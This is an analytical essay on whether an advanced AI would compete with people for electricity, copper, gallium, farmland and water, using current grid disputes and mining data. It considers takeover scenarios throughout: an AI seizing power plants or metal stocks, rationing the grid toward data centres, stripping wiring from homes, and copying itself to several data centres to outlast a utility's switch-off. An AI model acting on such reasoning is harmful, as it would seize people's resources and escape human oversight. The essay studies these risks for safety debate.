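Data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) of electricity in 2024 and about 485 TWh in 2025. The International Energy Agency projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030. The world generates about 31,000 TWh a year, so data centres now use about 1.6% of it. Much of this use has little to do with advanced AI, since data centres also store photographs and process payments.

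Use grew by a factor of 485 ÷ 415 = 1.169 between 2024 and 2025, or about 17%. If it kept growing at that rate, the number of years *t* until data centres used as much as the whole world generates today would satisfy

485 × 1.169ᵗ = 31,000,

which gives *t* ≈ 27. If their use doubled every year instead, the equation would be 485 × 2ᵗ = 31,000, and *t* would be about six.

Neither number is a forecast. The first is based on one year's growth rate continuing for a quarter of a century, while the International Energy Agency's projection implies slower growth, of about 14% a year until 2030. It also treats the world's electricity generation as constant. If generation grew by 3% a year, data centres' electricity use would take about 33 years to match it, rather than 27. If their use instead rose by 70 TWh every year, as it did in 2025, reaching 31,000 TWh would take more than four centuries.

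The doubling case runs into physical limits much sooner. In the sixth year alone, data centres would need an extra 15,500 TWh, half of what all the world's power stations now produce in a year. People could not build power plants and lines that fast, and an AI probably could not either unless it already had a vast robot workforce. The doubling case still shows how briefly a small starting share would delay a clash over electricity if those limits were removed.

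Sales of AI computing power have more than doubled each year since 2024, but data centres' electricity use has grown far more slowly, partly because newer chips do more calculations per watt and partly because AI is only part of their work.

A world share of 1.6% is also a poor guide to conditions in any particular place, because data centres cluster where land, cables and power are easy to get. People there can face a shortage while the world as a whole has plenty. Three disputes in the United States show how people react. They involve governors, regulators, utilities, technology companies and their neighbours, but no AI is a party to any of them.

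### Texas: who may connect

By summer 2026, companies had asked ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record peak, reached on 22 July, was 91 gigawatts, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit the data centres in the queue before connecting any more of them. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists what developers had to disclose, including their owners, tax breaks, water use and any power plants of their own.

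Most of the demand in the queue will probably never exist. If the data centres in the queue all ran around the clock, they would use about 3,700 TWh a year, more than seven times what all the world's data centres used in 2025. The chairman of the utility commission said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." In September, ERCOT placed only 66 gigawatts in its firmest category and excluded 302 gigawatts from its first group study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

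Abbott added a second pause on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. That pause ended in mid-November, and the first permit afterwards appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). The pause on grid connections seems to remain in force. National Law Review reports that there was no public sign by 28 November that it had ended. ERCOT's findings are due on 10 December, and the commission plans to discuss them a week later.

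The outcome also depends on a change of governor. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Voters had many other things to consider, so the result is weak evidence that data centres caused his defeat. But candidates from both parties now have a reason to appear strict about them.

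### The PJM region: who pays

In the PJM region, the dispute is mainly about money. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year, whether or not they run much. Every plant that sells in an area gets the same price, so when supply is tight, a modest increase in demand can raise the payments for all the capacity already in use. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the following results.

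| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Capacity bought × price |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

The last three prices were at caps that federal regulators approved. Without the cap, the latest price would have been $554.72 and the total $29.7 billion, according to a PJM simulation that Phillips reports in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*. Even at the cap, PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less than its reliability standard requires, and only 525 megawatts of what it bought came from new or enlarged power plants. PJM stresses that such a shortfall means thinner reserves and more risk but does not make a blackout certain.

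By a rough calculation, capacity for a home that needs three kilowatts would cost about $2.60 a month at the 2024/25 price and about $24.60 at the 2025/26 price, an increase of $22. Actual increases in New Jersey were similar. According to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*, the state's utility board said in June 2025 that capacity prices were the main cause of increases of $22.67 to $28.02 a month. Other customers saw much smaller increases, because some suppliers own plants or had fixed their prices in advance.

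Analysts disagree about how much of this is due to data centres. PJM's independent market monitor attributes to them $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Phillips advises caution with the $6.3 billion, which was a preliminary figure. The research firm SemiAnalysis mostly blames PJM itself. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that errors in PJM's planning model cost its customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells energy data to the industry, so it is not neutral. But the biggest jump in the table came in the year that PJM changed how it rates the reliability of power plants, which suggests that demand is only part of the explanation.

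PJM wants to fill the gap with a one-time purchase of new capacity on contracts of up to 15 years. In September, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) largely accepted the plan but suspended it for five months, mostly because households might pay for capacity that data centres need. PJM (2026) filed an amended version on 29 October that allocates the cost according to where large new loads are growing, and it hopes to start buying on 1 March 2027. The purchase may be much smaller than PJM first intended. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that utilities have since lowered their forecasts for large loads, and that analysts at the bank Jefferies think as little as 630 megawatts might be enough.

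The argument over bills continues. On 30 November, Monterose (2026) reported in *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns* that Ohio's consumer advocate and other watchdogs had asked FERC to stop PJM's next auction, planned for December.

### Loudoun County: whether to build at all

Northern Virginia has the largest collection of data centres in the world, many of them in Loudoun County. In September 2026, the county's board voted to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that New York State began a year-long halt in July.

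A pause on new applications does not affect existing data centres, and neither does the Texas order. None of these measures switched off a data centre that was already running. People have reacted to a big new competitor for electricity by slowing its growth and arguing about the cost. They might well react more strongly to a machine that was taking power without permission, but even then the operators of a seized data centre would have some time before a public hearing led to action against them.

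### Would an AI take every source of energy?

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, believes that any sufficiently advanced set of agents will "monopolize all energy sources", including sunlight, fossil fuels and geothermal heat, and leave none for others. The claim appears in a document listing 21 of its beliefs about AI. *Bounty for Evidence on Some of Palisade Research's Beliefs* (benwr and Ladish, 2024) offered money for the best evidence for and against them.

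The claim follows fairly directly from instrumental convergence if the agents have insatiable goals. They can use the energy from a power station that serves a city, and they have no reason to leave the station alone once they no longer need or fear the city.

Milan W, a commenter on the post by benwr and Ladish, makes two objections. The first is that even a superintelligence has limited time and equipment, so using them on one project means giving up another. The most efficient way to expand might bypass the supplies people use, at least for a while, because asteroids and sunlight in orbit would be easier to take. The second is that an AI might care slightly about people. Most people in rich countries want wild chimpanzees to survive, although few would give up much for them, and a superintelligence with a similarly weak preference might take everything except the Earth.

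The phrase "at least for a while" is a major concession, since an AI with an insatiable goal would come back for human power stations later. Only the second objection gives a reason to expect lasting protection, and it assumes the AI is not entirely indifferent to humans. The comparison with chimpanzees is also worrying, because people have cleared much of the forest where chimpanzees lived, and the species is endangered despite human goodwill.

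The phrase "sufficiently advanced" makes Palisade's claim hard to test. If an AI left people with some electricity, a defender of the claim could always reply that the AI wasn't advanced enough yet. Testing the claim requires specifying what an AI at a particular stage could do with the energy and where else it could get it.

### The shared grid, private plants and desert sun

At first, an AI's machines would limit how much electricity it needs. Data centres used an average of about 55 gigawatts in 2025, while the world's power stations produced about 3,500. An AI that took over every power station would have no use for most of their output, and the surplus would be harder to store than copper. A monopoly on energy would become useful only once the AI had factories, smelters and robots to run, and by then it would have other ways of getting power.

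The advantage of the existing grid is that it already has fuel contracts, spare parts and crews who know the equipment, and it reaches the buildings where the chips are. An AI that started in one of today's data centres would draw power from the same grid as everyone else. It would therefore compete with people for electricity first, then move to other supplies as it became able to build them. Milan W describes these stages in a different order.

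Companies have already begun that move on a small scale. Kern finds that the Texas projects actually going ahead tend to have their own power, and gives the example of a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no grid connection. Running purely on their own generation might also exempt data centres from Abbott's August order, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026), as might being in one of the roughly 50 counties that ERCOT doesn't serve.

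A private gas plant avoids competition for wires and reserves, but it still burns gas that could have heated homes or supplied a public power station, and it uses a turbine that a utility might have bought. Neighbours may also face problems unrelated to electricity, such as higher rents. Kern reports that rents are up nearly 50% in Abilene, where Oracle and OpenAI have their Stargate campus.

Remote solar power would interfere with people much less. If solar panels in a desert produce a quarter of their rated output on average and need two hectares of land per megawatt, a data centre that draws 1,000 megawatts around the clock needs 4,000 megawatts of panels on 80 square kilometres of land, plus enough batteries to last through the night. On the same assumptions, and ignoring battery losses, generating as much electricity as the world does now would take about 280,000 square kilometres, or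 3% of the Sahara.

Computing suits remote, sunny places better than most work does. A data centre in a desert can send its results through a fibre-optic cable, and training a new AI model doesn't require quick replies. It would be a long time before an AI ran short of land or sunlight. But it would also need solar panels, batteries and transformers, which currently come from human-run factories that already have other customers. An AI in a hurry might therefore prefer a gas plant next to a pipeline, or a city's power station, to a better site that would take ten years to develop.

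### Damaging the grid or rationing it

An AI that runs on the grid would harm itself by disabling it. A blackout would stop the factories that make its replacement parts and, once the backup fuel ran out, its own processors. This is a reason to doubt stories in which an AI begins its takeover by causing a national blackout.

The reason weakens if the AI can run without the grid for long enough. The data centres that disconnected from the Virginia grid in July kept running on their own generators. The Department of Energy estimates that more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation is available across the United States, according to T&D World. Most backup generators run on diesel, which somebody has to deliver, so they can replace the grid for days rather than years. A blackout of a few days would still hurt a city far more than a data centre with full fuel tanks.

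An AI that maintained the grid very well might still not look after the people who use it. When a grid runs short of power, its operators cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied, and someone has to decide whom to cut off first. According to POWER, when the grid has to shed customers, Texas law requires utilities to cut off large users that connected after 2025 and have no critical function. PJM proposed a milder rule that would let a large user connect without bringing new capacity if it agreed to reduce its demand ahead of an emergency. FERC rejected the plan in October, partly because it seemed to discriminate against large users.

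An AI that controlled the grid could supply data centres first and homes last, even with the power stations and transmission lines in perfect condition and the voltage steady. Homes might be useful to it as customers it could disconnect when supply was tight, much as operators now pay factories to shut down on hot afternoons. The AI would keep power flowing to the people it needed, such as line crews, gas field staff and the technicians who maintain its chips, but this would protect everyone else only indirectly.

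### People with a hand on the switch

Both people and AI systems use electricity directly, whereas machines have no direct use for topsoil or fresh air. Their needs could therefore conflict from the start, but only over as much electricity as the AI's machines can consume. That amount is a small share of world supply, but it is large compared with the spare capacity in places where data centres cluster.

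A superintelligence would have much better alternatives to taking people's electricity than to taking their chips, because anyone with turbines or panels can generate power, and there is far more sunlight than people use. But taking over an existing plant could save years of construction. How much that delay matters depends on the AI's goal and on whether it expects somebody to switch it off while it builds.

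People could respond unusually directly, because a utility can disconnect a building within seconds. An AI that depended on the public grid would risk losing all its electricity if it openly took some from people. It would do better to pay for its power, and most of the harm would then come through higher prices. The threat of disconnection has limits, since backup generators can keep a site running for a while and a utility would hesitate to cut off a site that also serves banks and hospitals. An AI that had copied itself to data centres in several countries would also survive the loss of one.

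Public policy is gradually weakening this threat. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes new rules that six regional grid operators have proposed for large users. The proposals differ on whether a project must bring its own power supply. The Texas audit asks developers what they have done to rely less on the public grid. This makes sense for households, because a data centre with its own power plant competes with them less for reserves and wires. But the grid operator can no longer turn off such a data centre, so anyone who wants to stop it has to cut off its gas supply.

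## Ore and refined metal

Private power plants need generators, transformers and cables, all of which contain copper, which conducts electricity better than any metal except silver. Two parties can't use the same piece of copper at once, but unlike a kilowatt-hour, copper can be reused. Someone can melt down an old cable decades later and make a new one. An AI could therefore get copper from unmined rock or from things people have already made.

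### What it means to run out

Geologists measure how much copper is left in several ways, and their estimates differ by a factor of thousands. Reserves are the metal in known deposits that miners could extract at a profit with today's prices and technology. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), a U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) summary, puts the world's reserves at 980 million tonnes. Resources also include known deposits that aren't yet profitable to mine and deposits that geologists expect to be found. Copper resources total about 5 billion tonnes, of which 3.5 billion are undiscovered.

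Crustal abundance is the average concentration of an element in the Earth's crust, whether or not anyone could extract it. For copper it is about 60 grams per tonne of rock. At that concentration, the top kilometre of the continents contains about 24 trillion tonnes of copper, almost 25,000 times the reserves.

Miners extracted about 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, so the reserves would last about 43 years at that rate. Copper could last longer, because companies have little reason to prove deposits they won't mine for decades, and a higher price turns some resources into reserves. The industry has added 400 million tonnes to its reserves and resources since 2005, largely by finding more copper around existing mines, according to S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026).

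Each tonne of metal tends to take more effort to produce over time, because miners usually take the richest ore first. The copper content of ore from South American mines has fallen from about 1.3% in 2000 to about 0.7% now, so miners there process 143 tonnes of ore to get a tonne of copper, up from 77. "Running out" of a metal usually means that each further tonne costs more and takes more energy to produce, until buyers turn to something else.

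### Data centres in the copper market

S&P Global estimates that data centres used 1.1 million tonnes of copper in 2025, or 4% of world demand, and forecasts that they will use 2.5 million tonnes in 2040, or 6%. Mining companies, metal traders and Google supported the study, and at least the miners may benefit if governments think copper is scarce.

The International Energy Agency forecasts much lower copper demand from data centres. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* puts the agency's figure for 2030 at 512,000 tonnes, while S&P Global expects 1.8 million. The forecasts probably differ partly because S&P Global includes duplicate backup equipment and the power infrastructure that connects data centres to the grid, and assumes that a lack of electricity never delays construction. On either forecast, buildings, vehicles and power lines will use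 far more copper than data centres.

S&P Global expects copper supply to fall 10 million tonnes short of demand in 2040 unless companies invest in more mines. The IEA projects a 25% deficit in 2035, down from the 30% it projected a year earlier. Buyers can't use more copper than is available, so these are in effect forecasts that the price will rise until some buyers give up or new mines open. The price rose above $14,000 a tonne in May 2026, according to *Acid test* (2026), a trade-press article on the IEA's latest outlook.

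S&P Global finds that a new copper mine takes 17 years on average to go from discovery to production. Exploration, studies and litigation take up 12.2 of those years, and construction only 2.3. An AI could probably speed up the exploration, and one that ignored the law could skip the permits. But some of the delay comes from consulting people who live near the site and from lawsuits by those who object. An AI that bypassed these people would come into conflict with them over land and water before it mined any copper.

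AI companies can easily outbid other buyers for copper. S&P Global describes a 230-megawatt AI data centre that costs $3 billion and needs nearly 10,000 tonnes of copper, worth about $115 million at December 2025 prices. Copper is less than 4% of the total cost, so even a doubling of its price would hardly change the developer's plans. It would affect a utility replacing old equipment more, because copper makes up 10–15% of the price of transformers and power cables, according to the IEA. Memory chips have similarly gone to the buyers least sensitive to price.

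### Gallium, a by-product

The supply of gallium is much tighter, although the metal is not especially rare. Chip makers use it in power converters and optical components. Earth's crust contains about 19 grams of gallium per tonne, roughly a third as much as copper. The world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, according to TrueSource Metals, a trade site that relays USGS data. Refiners produced only about 900 tonnes in 2025, and at that rate the gallium in bauxite would last for over a thousand years.

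The bottleneck is in processing. The IEA points out that refiners recover gallium mainly as a by-product of aluminium and zinc, so its supply responds only weakly to its price. USGS's *Gallium* (2026) puts China's share of primary production at 99%. The Chinese government introduced export controls in August 2023 and banned exports to the United States in December 2024. By spring 2026, gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Companies have announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece and elsewhere, but only one or two specialised suppliers sell the equipment for purifying gallium to the standard that chip makers need.

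The IEA forecasts, according to The Oregon Group, that data centres in 2030 will need gallium equal to 11% of what the world used in 2024, and copper equal to 2%. AI might therefore run short of gallium before copper. Seizing bauxite mines would not be enough to prevent this, because extracting gallium from bauxite requires a refinery equipped to recover it.

### Grinding copper out of rock

With enough energy, an AI could in principle extract copper from rock that contains too little of it to be worth mining today. Processing starts with crushing the ore and grinding it to powder, which takes roughly 20 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per tonne of hard rock. Producing a tonne of copper takes 200 tonnes of rock at a grade of 0.5%, and roughly 17,000 tonnes at the average concentration in the Earth's crust. The figures below cover only crushing and grinding, and assume that no copper is lost and that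 electricity costs 10 cents per kWh.

| Rock | Amount per tonne of copper | Energy | Cost of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% ore | 200 tonnes | 4,000 kWh | $400 |
| 0.1% ore | 1,000 tonnes | 20,000 kWh | $2,000 |
| Average crust | 17,000 tonnes | 340,000 kWh | $34,000 |

At a copper price of $13,500 a tonne, the copper from average crust would be worth more than the electricity needed to grind the rock if power cost less than about 4 cents per kWh. At 1 cent, the electricity would cost $3,400 per tonne of copper. This suggests that anyone with cheap enough power might be able to mine copper from ordinary rock.

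But electricity for grinding is a small part of the cost of mining. S&P Global puts the running cost of copper mines at $30.20 per tonne of ore in 2024. For 200 tonnes, that is about $6,000, including only about $400 for grinding. The rest includes labour, diesel and chemicals. At the same cost per tonne, 17,000 tonnes of ordinary rock would cost over $500,000, nearly 40 times what the copper would sell for. So an AI would need very cheap machines and workers as well as cheap electricity. Robots might eventually provide both, but building them takes copper.

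### Skinner's barrier

A more basic objection comes from the geologist Brian Skinner, who argued in the 1970s that scarce metals such as copper have a "mineralogical barrier". In ore, most of the copper sits in grains of copper minerals, many of them compounds with sulphur. Grinding frees these grains, and the operator can float them off on air bubbles and discard the rest of the rock. A typical mine therefore sends only about four tonnes of material to the furnace per tonne of copper, instead of 200.

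In ordinary rock, most copper atoms are scattered through silicate minerals, the compounds of silicon and oxygen that make up most of the crust. They replace atoms such as iron or magnesium inside the crystals, so even fine grinding frees no copper grains to separate by flotation. Extracting the copper requires breaking down the silicate itself with heat or chemicals. Skinner's barrier for copper lies at a grade of about 0.1%, and below it the energy needed for each tonne of copper jumps.

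Heating a tonne of rock until it melts takes roughly 450 kWh, more than 20 times as much as grinding it. Melting the 17,000 tonnes needed for one tonne of copper would take about 7.7 million kWh, and would produce only molten rock with a little copper in it. If the world got its 23 million tonnes of copper a year this way, melting would use nearly six times as much electricity as all power stations now generate. An operator could reuse some of the heat. It could also dissolve the rock in acid instead, but that would take enormous amounts of acid.

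A shortage of sulphuric acid can limit copper production even at today's scale. According to *Acid test*, producers use the acid to dissolve more than 15% of the world's mined copper out of ore. In 2026, conflict in the Middle East cut off much of the trade in sulphur, from which the acid is made, and China stopped exporting the acid itself. Some copper producers reportedly had only enough acid for 30 to 60 days.

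Skinner's barrier is lower in some rocks than in others. Some basalts hold much of their copper in tiny sulphide grains, which an AI might be able to separate. An AI might also get copper as a by-product if it were already breaking down rock for aluminium and iron, much as people now get gallium. The 17,000 tonnes of average crust that contain one tonne of copper also contain about 1,400 tonnes of aluminium and 850 tonnes of iron.

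It might also do without most of the copper. Skinner expected people to turn to abundant metals rather than cross the barrier, and Flanagan lists aluminium as a substitute for copper in power cables and electrical equipment. An aluminium cable has to be thicker to carry the same current, but this is less of a problem for a power line across a desert than inside a crowded server rack.

Cheap energy can therefore replace rich ore, but only down to a certain grade. Grinding enough 0.1% ore to supply all the world's copper would take about 460 TWh a year, slightly less than data centres used in 2025. An AI with its own power plants and mining robots could probably supply that energy, and it would then have much less reason to fight over the best deposits. If it went on to extract copper from ordinary rock, it would need far more energy, and the contest over ore would become a contest over energy,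 which people might well lose.

### Copper that people already use

An AI could avoid Skinner's barrier by taking copper that people have already refined. S&P Global estimates that buildings, power grids, vehicles and machines contain more than 450 million tonnes of it, nearly 20 years of mining at the present rate. That is about 55 kilograms for each of 8.2 billion people, worth some $740 at $13,500 a tonne. The copper for the 230-megawatt data centre would equal the shares of about 180,000 people.

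This metal takes far less energy to process than ore does. Melting a tonne of copper takes about 170 kWh in theory. Even if a real furnace used twice that, it would need less than a tenth of the energy it takes to grind enough 0.5% ore to yield a tonne of copper. Some equipment is also rich in copper. S&P Global gives the example of a power transformer that contains over a tonne of it, about 30% of the transformer's mass. That is 60 times the concentration in 0.5% ore.

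A house has a much lower concentration of copper. If it weighs 100 tonnes and contains 150 kilograms of copper, its grade is 0.15%, well below that of most mines. But a person or a robot can pull out the copper wires and pipes without grinding up the house. Suppose this takes 40 hours and each hour costs $20. The copper then costs about $5,300 a tonne before transport and melting, close to the $6,000 for mining 0.5% ore. These inputs are guesses, and a slower robot would make the house a bad source.

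The comparison also depends on how long the AI would have to wait for a mine. Stripping beats mining when the cost of taking the copper plus the expected loss from people's response (*c* + *r*) is less than the cost of mining it (*e*), including the cost of delay. If the AI's industry doubled every year, as robot production does in the case Cotra put to Lee, a tonne of copper now could be worth about five tonnes 2.3 years later, which is the average time it takes to build a mine. If the AI also had to go through the years of studies and lawsuits, it would lose far more by waiting.

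An AI that needed copper quickly could most easily take it from warehouses, without dismantling anything. Flanagan estimates that producers, consumers and metal exchanges in the United States held 450,000 tonnes of refined copper at the end of 2025, up from 123,000 a year earlier. That is enough for about 45 data centres of the size in S&P Global's example. An AI with money could instead buy the copper for about $6 billion.

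### Wrecking houses for their bricks

People who doubt that a superintelligence would clash with humans sometimes say it wouldn't wreck houses for their bricks. They are right about bricks, because bricks are baked clay, and an AI that wanted the clay's silicon, oxygen or aluminium could dig them up almost anywhere with less trouble.

The remark is much less convincing for wires. S&P Global notes that theft is one of the main reasons users replace copper with other materials. A copper thief takes the cables out of an empty house and leaves the bricks. The repairs may cost many times what the copper sells for, but the thief doesn't pay for them. An indifferent AI would also ignore the damage to the owner, unless the owner or somebody else could make it pay.

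As long as an AI ran on the public grid, it would have a selfish reason not to strip transformers, substations and thick cables, which are some of the richest sources of metal. That reason would be weaker for the wiring in homes and the copper in private cars.

### Scrap, mines and hostile suppliers

An AI needs metal, but it might not need much at first. According to S&P Global, a humanoid robot contains four to eight kilograms of copper. The million or so robots in Cotra's smaller estimates would need at most about 8,000 tonnes of copper, less than the single data centre. A billion robots, at the top of Lee's range, would need up to eight million tonnes, about a third of what miners now produce in a year. Cables, factories and power plants for all those robots would add a good deal more.

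A superintelligence could get a lot of copper from what people throw away. S&P Global estimates that about 8.4 million tonnes of copper reached the end of its useful life in 2025, and people recovered only half of it. The other half, much of it abandoned or in landfills, is nearly four times what data centres used that year. This copper is hard to collect because it is scattered and mixed with other materials, but cheap robots that can keep doing slow work might be very good at it, and hardly anyone would object. An AI with a satiable goal might never need another source, but if its goal were insatiable, it would also want the copper in people's buildings, however much it found in landfills or, later, in asteroids.

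A utility can switch off a data centre, but people would have to physically take back any copper an AI already had. They could still stop supplying more. Copper supply depends heavily on a small number of large sites. In 2025, the world lost 1.5 million tonnes of copper to accidents and other disruptions, over 6% of mine output, and the Grasberg mine in Indonesia may not fully recover from a mudflow until 2028. China has about half of the world's smelting capacity. Workers or governments that wanted to cut off an AI's copper supply would have many places to do it.

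This means an AI that still depends on human miners would have more to lose than to gain by stealing metal. The 450,000 tonnes in American stocks equal about a week of world mining, and by seizing them the AI would risk losing its supply for years. It might seize them anyway if it expected people to shut it down soon, or if one quick burst of construction would make it independent. Better robots would reduce its dependence on miners but would not necessarily make it prefer mining to taking metal already in use, because robots that can maintain an underground crusher can probably also strip wiring from buildings.

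## Farmland, water and a habitable climate

Machines and people both use copper, chips and electricity, but food, fresh water, breathable air and mild weather seem to matter only to living things. A processor doesn't eat, and it works well at temperatures that would kill a person. One might therefore expect people to keep these things whatever happened to the other resources, because a superintelligence would not want them.

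### Do smarter beings want different things?

Some people who expect AI and humanity to separate turn this into a general rule: the more intelligent a being is, the more the resources it values differ from those of simpler beings. Bacteria need sugar, while people also want money, love and internet jokes, which are no use to bacteria. If the pattern continues, a superintelligence will want things that people can't understand and won't miss.

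People did develop more refined wants, but they kept the old ones. Someone who lives for poetry still has to eat, and a joke on the internet passes through copper cables and servers that may run on coal. The farms and mines that support these refined tastes have displaced wild grasses and insects from vast areas, even though people had no use for either.

Rats and pigeons thrive in cities, but they live on scraps and ledges that people don't want. North American prairie plants needed land that farmers wanted, and farmers ploughed up most of it. Better evidence that humans and a superintelligence could avoid competing for land comes from places such as New England, where forest has grown back on old farms because farmers elsewhere produce more food per hectare. Technology can reduce demand for a kind of land, at least when that demand has a limit, as it does for farmland because people can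 only eat so much. An AI with an insatiable goal would find a use for any land that its better methods freed.

### One person's field

The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, or 2,000 square metres. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 100 watts. Suppose an AI covered that person's field with solar panels. The desert solar farm discussed earlier needed two hectares per megawatt and produced a quarter of its rated output on average. Farmland is usually cloudier, so 15% is a safer assumption:

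(0.2 ÷ 2) megawatts × 0.15 = 0.015 megawatts, or 15 kilowatts.

That is 150 times what the person's body uses. Crops do so much worse because they grow for only part of the year and turn very little of the sunlight into food.

Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that a modern GPU draws 1,000 watts or more, while a human brain runs on 20. The field could therefore power 15 processors at most. If machines ever became as efficient as brains, it could power 750 of them. Greater efficiency would make each field more valuable to an AI with an insatiable goal, though people often suggest that more efficient AI would need less land.

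On these assumptions, all the world's cropland would supply about 123 terawatts (a terawatt is 1,000 gigawatts). People now use about 18 terawatts of energy in all forms (Naudé 2026, *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*). The Sahara alone could supply about 115 terawatts. An AI that wanted a lot of solar power would do better to start there, because the sun is stronger and very few farmers would object.

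How long the deserts would last depends on how fast the AI's industry grew. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the growth rate from US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. Binder finds that if robots could do all the work and the economy reinvested nearly everything it made, output could double about once a year with today's technology. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years. Electricity would grow more slowly at first, taking about four years to double and another two to double again.

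If electricity generation then kept doubling every two years, it would grow from today's 3.5 terawatts to the 115 terawatts the Sahara could supply in about 12 years. Covering all the world's cropland with solar panels as well would allow roughly one more doubling, or two more years of growth.

An AI with even a weak reason to leave farms alone would therefore lose little by doing so. Without such a reason, an AI would still gain something by taking them, and might do so before the deserts were full. Farmland tends to be flat and close to roads and power lines, so some of it would be more convenient than the middle of the Sahara.

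### Water and air

Machines use fresh water, mostly for cooling. Evaporating a litre carries away about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a 1,000-megawatt data centre that got rid of all its heat this way would evaporate about 36 million litres a day. That is enough for the homes of 240,000 people using 150 litres each a day. In a dry region this could cause serious trouble, although the same water would irrigate only about 20 square kilometres of crops.

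Fresh water is also easy to replace. Desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours, so a data centre on the coast could make all its cooling water with about 0.5% of its electricity. It could also cool itself directly with seawater, or with air. An AI would have little reason to fight over a river unless it was in a hurry or far from the sea.

Air is safer still. An AI might prefer to avoid oxygen because it corrodes metal, but filling a sealed factory with nitrogen is far easier than changing the atmosphere. Burning fuel also consumes oxygen. Naudé estimates that all exploitable fossil fuels contain at least 5 trillion tonnes of carbon, and burning 5 trillion tonnes would use up only about 1% of the oxygen in the air. The carbon dioxide released would be a much bigger problem than the lost oxygen.

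### Made of atoms

In his best-known sentence on the subject, Yudkowsky writes that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Nate Soares, who co-wrote the mathematical model that features idle robots, quotes it in an essay on why an indifferent AI would destroy humanity.

An AI seeking matter or energy would have much more reason to take farmland than human bodies. A body is mostly oxygen, carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen, which are all common in air and water. All living people together contain about 90 million tonnes of carbon, roughly 0.01% of the amount in the atmosphere. The fat and protein in an adult hold perhaps 700 megajoules of energy, which solar panels on that person's share of cropland would produce in 13 hours.

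In *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), Soares says that burning a square metre of the biosphere (all living things together) yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. He warns that he is quoting from memory and hasn't done the calculation for years.

The figure is easy to check. In a separate paper, Naudé quotes an estimate that all living matter weighs about 2 trillion tonnes, including water, and would cover the Earth to a depth of 4 millimetres. That is 3.9 kilograms per square metre. If half of it is water and each dry kilogram releases 18 megajoules, burning it would yield 35 megajoules per square metre. The ground receives about 170 watts of sunlight per square metre on average, or 15 megajoules a day, so burning all living matter would release as much energy as a little over two days of sunlight, averaged over the planet.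 But nearly all living matter is on land, where there are about 13 kilograms per square metre, so the figure there is about eight days.

So the number Soares remembered for land is roughly right. It would be higher if "collecting" meant using a solar panel that captures a fifth of the light, although a power station burning wood would also waste more than half the heat.

On the same assumptions, the biosphere holds as much energy as people now use in about 32 years, but the Earth absorbs that much from the Sun in less than two days. A commenter on Soares's essay objects that the biosphere is a store of energy built up over a long time, which an AI could burn only once. Another replies that the AI could burn it and then put solar panels on the bare ground.

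Thirty-two years of energy would be very valuable to an AI with today's industry, but that AI would not have the machines to cut, dry and move a trillion tonnes of vegetation. By the time it did, its power plants might be producing as much energy in a few months. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Soares, calls the energy in the biosphere a rounding error.

Soares again argues that an indifferent AI can harvest both the Sun and the forests, as long as the forests yield more energy than the harvest takes. But for years the AI might get more energy by having its robots install solar panels instead of harvesting forests. The argument becomes strong once the AI has machines to spare, though even then the land under the forests may matter more than the fuel in them.

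### Harm that nobody intends

Christiano finds it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrial growth would ruin the climate. In his view, an AI that developed as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat and kill many people, without wanting their bodies or their forests. Soares has since described the danger similarly, saying in an interview with Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" when an AI uses the world's resources for its own ends.

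They disagree about why an AI would be in such a hurry. Christiano thinks the most likely reason is conflict between AIs. If all of them grow a few days faster, they gain almost nothing as a group, but one AI that gets a few days ahead of its rivals may end up with a much larger share of everything. Soares doesn't expect drawn-out contests, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, the winner has no rival to outrun, but he thinks it would still hurry to reach distant galaxies before they move out of range.

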